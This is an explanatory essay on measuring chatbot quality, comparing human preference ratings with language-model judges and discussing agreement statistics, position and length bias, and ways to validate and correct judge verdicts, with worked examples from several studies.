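Knowing that a machine wrote a reply could change how people rate it. This is unlikely to distort Arena's rankings, because visitors know that both answers come from models. It matters more when a study compares a chatbot with human counsellors.

In their second experiment with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues gave 801 people machine-written replies and told some that a person had written them. Labelling the replies as human-written made no significant difference to how far people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. Flattery affected people more if they saw the adviser as objective.

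This doesn't settle whether labels affect how caring a reply seems. Someone could follow a machine's advice and still find it colder than the same words from a friend. To measure this, researchers need to give people identical replies with randomly assigned labels and ask how caring each one seems. If they compare labelled replies from chatbots and counsellors instead, they can't tell whether a difference comes from the words or from what readers believe about the writer.

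Hiding whether a person or a chatbot wrote each reply is the fairest way to compare the writing, but people who use chatbots usually know that they are talking to one. A study of emotional support should therefore also measure how people respond when they know who or what is replying.

### Why preference ratings are still useful

Preference ratings record reactions that no answer key can contain. The best way to find out whether a reply made a grieving person feel understood is to ask them. Their answer is useful even when the reply was too flattering, because it helps explain why people return to a chatbot that may not be good for them.

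Ratings also catch many obvious failures. Hosking and colleagues found that overall quality scores reflected six of the ten kinds of error they studied, and refusals to answer lowered the scores most. The other four kinds each appeared in less than 1% of the answers, so the study had little chance of detecting their effect. More than 97% of the time, workers gave lower ratings to answers that belonged to a different question.

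Researchers can also use large collections of votes to find and measure the faults in them. LMSYS could estimate the effect of length only because it had both the answers and the votes. Arena states in its leaderboard policy that it publishes its ranking software and releases data so that anyone can audit the results. Singh and colleagues drew most of the roughly 2 million comparisons in their critique from data that Arena had made public.

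## Can a language model replace the human raters?

A language model can replace most human raters when the answers differ a lot in quality and it has exact instructions on what to look for. It is much less reliable at choosing between two good answers, which ranking leading models usually requires. A model whose ratings matched human ratings on one set of answers can also fail to match them on another.

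### How a model judge works

A model judge is a language model that grades or compares answers in place of a person. Its prompt contains the user's message and one or two answers, and specifies the criteria and the format of the verdict, such as a score from 1 to 5 or a choice between A and B.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, used both kinds of verdict. In their experiment, Lend an Ear, 968 Americans each had three short text conversations with GPT-4o, which played someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job or a parent. The participants had to offer support. GPT-4o then acted as the judge and rated each participant from 1 to 5 on six criteria. Three are helpful: encouraging the other person to say more (E), validating their feelings (V) and showing understanding (U). The other three are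 unhelpful: giving unrequested advice (A), turning the conversation to oneself (S) and dismissing feelings (D). The total is

score = (E + V + U) − (A + S + D)

and runs from −12 to 12. Someone who kept telling a grieving person to move on might get 1, 1 and 1 for the helpful criteria and 5, 1 and 4 for the unhelpful ones, for a score of −7.

GPT-4o also compared pairs of conversations about the same trouble and chose the better one in each pair. Kumar and colleagues collected 50,000 of these choices and turned them into Elo scores.

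The main reason to use a language model as a judge is that it is cheaper than paying people. Comparing every pair of 10 models on 100 prompts takes 4,500 comparisons, and comparing 20 models takes 19,000. Kumar and colleagues paid people about $3 for ten comparisons, so 50,000 human choices would have cost about $15,000. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) estimate in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* that testing one model with a judge costs $2 to $20 on benchmarks of 500 to 805 questions.

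To validate a judge, researchers have people assess a sample of the same answers and compare the verdicts. The percentage of matching verdicts can be misleading. If a judge and a person each call 90% of answers acceptable at random, they will still agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, used a judge to look for helpful and harmful behaviour in 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models. The majority of their experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, with a kappa of 0.667. Together, these figures imply that 50% agreement would be expected by chance. The result is fairly good, but each verdict concerned one observable behaviour, and there is more room for disagreement about which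 of two replies is better overall.

### A consistent judge can still be wrong

A judge that gave every answer 70 out of 100 would be perfectly consistent but useless for telling good answers from bad ones. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured consistency separately from agreement with people. Nine people scored 300 answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Two small models that run on an ordinary computer then scored each answer three times with the same instructions.

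| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people's average score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Mean absolute error | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average offset | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

Llama's scores were more consistent than the other judge's but matched people's scores less closely. The two judges' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than either judge's did with people's. A similar score from a second model is therefore weak evidence that people would agree.

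Both judges did best on factual questions, with correlations of 0.592 and 0.678. On writing, the correlations were only 0.156 and 0.132.

Larger judges would probably do better. Both of these judges are old, and the answers they scored came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. The average correlation between two human raters' scores was 0.967. People rarely agree that closely about open-ended answers, so the results may not carry over to questions about feeling or taste.

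### Conversations about personal troubles

Lend an Ear provides some of the best evidence for using language models as judges. Kumar and colleagues took 150 conversations, 15 from each tenth of the judge's ranking. They showed ten pairs to each of 150 other people and asked which conversation would make someone with a trouble feel more heard. A Bradley–Terry model turned the 1,500 choices into a human ranking. This ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the ranking from the judge's own choices and 0.75 with the scores on the six criteria.

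However, people often disagreed with the judge about individual pairs. The table shows how often they chose the conversation with the higher score on the six criteria. The last column comes from a curve fitted to all the comparisons.

| Difference in the judge's scores | People chose the higher-scored one | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 51% | 51% |
| 5 points | 73% | 65% |
| 10 points | 93% | 79% |

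When the judge's scores differed by one point, they predicted people's choices no better than chance. The correlation could still reach 0.85 because, as in the Llama 2 study, the sample covered a wide range of quality, from the conversations the judge rated lowest to those it rated highest.

The same table helps interpret the experiment's main result. Some participants received advice from an AI coach between conversations, which raised their scores by about 2.9 points. Kumar and colleagues say that an observer would prefer the conversation after coaching about two-thirds of the time, but their fitted curve gives about 58%. The coach and the judge were the same model using the same criteria, so without the human comparisons, the improvement might have meant only that people had learned how to score well with that model.

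How well this judge would rank chatbots is uncertain, because it was validated only on support written by people. When Kumar and colleagues had four language models play the supporter, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, the models scored highly and their wording varied much less than people's. If their scores are also close together, most comparisons between chatbots would fall in the range where the judge is little better than chance.

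The study also can't show whether anyone felt heard, because a language model played the person in trouble. The judge predicted what onlookers would think, and a real person in distress might have reacted differently.

### Short stories

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared human readers with language models as judges of texts that were closer in quality. For each of 20 story ideas, the researchers compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, using two settings for how long GPT-5 reasoned before writing. They also compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but less training in reasoning. Seven students of English or psychology read each pair without knowing which model had written which story. A group of models rated each story from 1 to 5 for authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and complexity, and the story with the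 higher average won.

| Comparison | Readers' votes for the first model | 95% interval | Pairs in which the judge chose the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic) and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 43–78% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 46–81% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 27–58% | 95% |

The GPT-5 results look worse for the judge than they are, because the readers' figures are shares of 140 votes and the judge's are shares of 20 pairs. Suppose each reader has a 63% chance of preferring GPT-5's story in every pair. GPT-5 is then the best guess for each pair, so a perfect judge would also choose it in all 20. But it would still be wrong to read "20 out of 20" as meaning that nearly all readers preferred GPT-5.

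The DeepSeek result is harder to explain this way. The readers slightly preferred V3, but not by a significant margin, while the judge chose R1 in 19 of 20 pairs. The judge and the readers agreed on only 30% of these pairs.

The readers also disagreed with each other, which the judge's verdicts did not show. Two readers chose the same story only 51.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. One reader voted for the models with more reasoning training in 80% of the pairs of stories, and another in 37%. No judge could have matched all seven readers, and seven others might have produced a different result.

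Readers leaned more clearly towards GPT-5 on empathy, one of the separate qualities, giving it about 69% of the votes at both settings, with intervals that excluded 50%. GPT-5 ranked low in FACET's emotional dialogues, so writing a story that conveys a character's feelings may be quite different from replying to an upset user.

Before using the judge, the researchers validated it on a set of older stories, some by people and some by models from 2023. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.644, but those stories varied much more in quality than the ones it later rated. As in Lend an Ear, a good result on a wide range of texts did little to predict how the judge would do on a narrow one.

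Part of the judge's preference may come from sentence length. GPT-5's sentences were 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's on average, and the judge tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences. Readers also tended to prefer the story with shorter sentences, but less consistently. Sentence length can't explain the DeepSeek result, because R1's and V3's sentences were about equally long.

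### Descriptions of emotion

*EmoPrefer* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can predict which description of an emotion people prefer. Each item is a video of one person talking, with two written descriptions of that person's emotional state. Three graduate students who study emotion recognition chose the better description or declared a tie. The test includes only the videos on which all three agreed.

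The best model, Qwen2.5-Omni, chose the same description as people about 67% of the time when ties were left out, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o matched them 59% of the time. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Lian and colleagues compare the best model's 67% with an upper limit of 69.3%, which is how often two of the students agreed when neither declared a tie. The real gap between the model and people is probably much larger than two points, because the 69.3% must include videos on which the students disagreed, while the models were tested only on videos with unanimous verdicts.

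The test also shows that a model can be consistent without agreeing with people. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model, giving the same verdict in 81% of cases when the two descriptions were swapped, but its choices matched people's only 61% of the time. Asking a model in both orders and taking the majority verdict improved most models' results. Combining the verdicts of several good models also helped, though adding weaker ones eventually made the result worse.

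### Order, length and family resemblance

The order in which a model sees two answers can have a very large effect on its verdict. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o compare answers from 15 models with answers from an older version of GPT-4, then repeated every comparison with the answers swapped. GPT-4o's two verdicts conflicted in 58.3% of the comparisons on one set of questions (AlpacaEval) and 50.7% on another (Arena-Hard). Random verdicts would conflict in 50%, so the order must have influenced many of GPT-4o's verdicts. Liu and colleagues sensibly discarded the conflicting verdicts, but this left them with no verdict on more than half of the comparisons.

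Judges often favour longer answers too. AlpacaEval, which uses a GPT-4 judge, publishes its results with and without a correction for length. The correction lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's win rate from 71.7% to 53.9% and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 32.0% to 46.5%, shrinking the gap between them from 40 points to 7. But the corrected scores matched Arena's ranking of 23 models no better than the original scores did (a correlation of 0.746, against 0.761 for the originals), so correcting for length doesn't guarantee that a judge will agree with people.

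Model judges can also favour models related to them. Liu and colleagues found signs of this in their own benchmark, AlignEval, which tests models as judges instead of grading their answers. The idea is that a model able to recognize a good answer can probably write one. Each model chooses between two answers in 2,671 cases and is scored on how well its choices match those of a stronger model.

The choice of that stronger model affected the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first of the 23 models when Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the verdicts counted as correct, but tenth when GPT-4o did. An earlier version of GPT-4o came second with GPT-4o's verdicts and joint seventh with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Related models may have learned similar standards for a good answer. A company that uses its own model to judge its chatbot could therefore get a flattering result without intending to.

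AlignEval's rankings correlated with Arena's at 0.86 or 0.89, depending on which model supplied the verdicts. IFEval, which tests whether models follow exact instructions, uses ordinary software for grading and reached 0.92 alone. Combining the two raised the correlation to about 0.95, which is limited support for using models' verdicts because IFEval did nearly as well without them. The 23 models also ranged from 10th to 119th on Arena, so most were easy to tell apart.

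### Judges trained on people's votes

A language model trained on human preferences to judge answers learns the raters' weaknesses along with their good judgment. In one common method, the model gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the model until the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to those scores, gives a high probability to the choices people made. If raters prefer longer answers, the model will predict their choices better by scoring longer answers higher.

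A verdict can even exaggerate the fault. Suppose two answers are equally good and 56% of voters choose the longer one. A well-trained judge gives the longer answer a score that is higher by

ln(0.56 / 0.44) = 0.24

This prediction correctly describes the voters. But if the judge has to pick a winner, it picks the longer answer every time, so a bias that changed a few votes decides every close comparison. Reporting the predicted 56% instead avoids exaggerating the bias but doesn't remove it.

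Checking such a judge against more votes of the same kind won't reveal the problem, because the judge and the voters make the same mistake. A judge that gives flattering answers higher scores could agree very well with users who prefer those answers too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Arena's votes are not a true gold standard, but use them for lack of a better alternative. A better check would compare the judge with people who know the subject, or test it on pairs of answers that differ only in length or flattery.

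### Scoring a model's personality

Some benchmarks now use judges to describe how a model communicates rather than whether it is correct. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* lists one, AA-PersonalityBench, in which judges assess 30 personality traits. The benchmark combines these traits into eight indexes and also measures 21 characteristics of communication.

Counted and judged characteristics need different checks. Software can count some characteristics, such as the number of words in a reply, and anyone with the replies can verify the result. The score for a judged trait such as warmth (an example, not necessarily one of the 30) depends on which model did the judging and what instructions it was given. Before choosing a chatbot by such a score, you would want to know how often people agreed with the model on each trait separately, because good agreement on whether a reply is formal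 would not show that the model can recognize warmth.

Combining traits into indexes can also hide differences, since a warm but evasive model could get the same average as a cold but frank one. The benchmark's questions are private, which makes it harder for companies to train models on them, but also harder for outsiders to put the same questions to human raters.

### When is a judge good enough?

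A judge is most useful for finding large differences. It can pick out the worst tenth of a chatbot's replies for people to read, or show that a new version has become much more dismissive. For a difference as small as one point in Lend an Ear, it is better to report a tie or ask people.

The instructions should also name specific, observable behaviour. "Did the reply give advice that the user hadn't asked for?" is easier to check than "Which reply is more empathetic?" Answer matching is the easiest task because the judge only compares an answer with a reference. There is no reference answer for how a grieving person should feel, so specific criteria are the nearest substitute. They still reflect somebody's view of a good reply, as FACET's penalty for lists showed.

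Finally, people should check a fresh sample of the answers the judge is grading. The short stories showed that an old check is not enough. If the true agreement is about 80%, measuring it to within five percentage points takes about 250 comparisons. At the rate Kumar and colleagues paid, this would cost about $75. Several people should rate each pair, which costs more but shows how much they agree with each other.

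The same sample can correct the judge's results. Suppose a judge prefers model A to model B in 80% of 10,000 pairs. In a random sample of 250 of those pairs, it prefers A in 78%, while people prefer A in 60%. The judge therefore favours A by about 18 points, and the corrected estimate is

80% − (78% − 60%) = 62%

The estimate is still uncertain by several points because it depends on only 250 human choices. Another 250 human choices would make it more precise, but another 10,000 verdicts from the judge would barely help.
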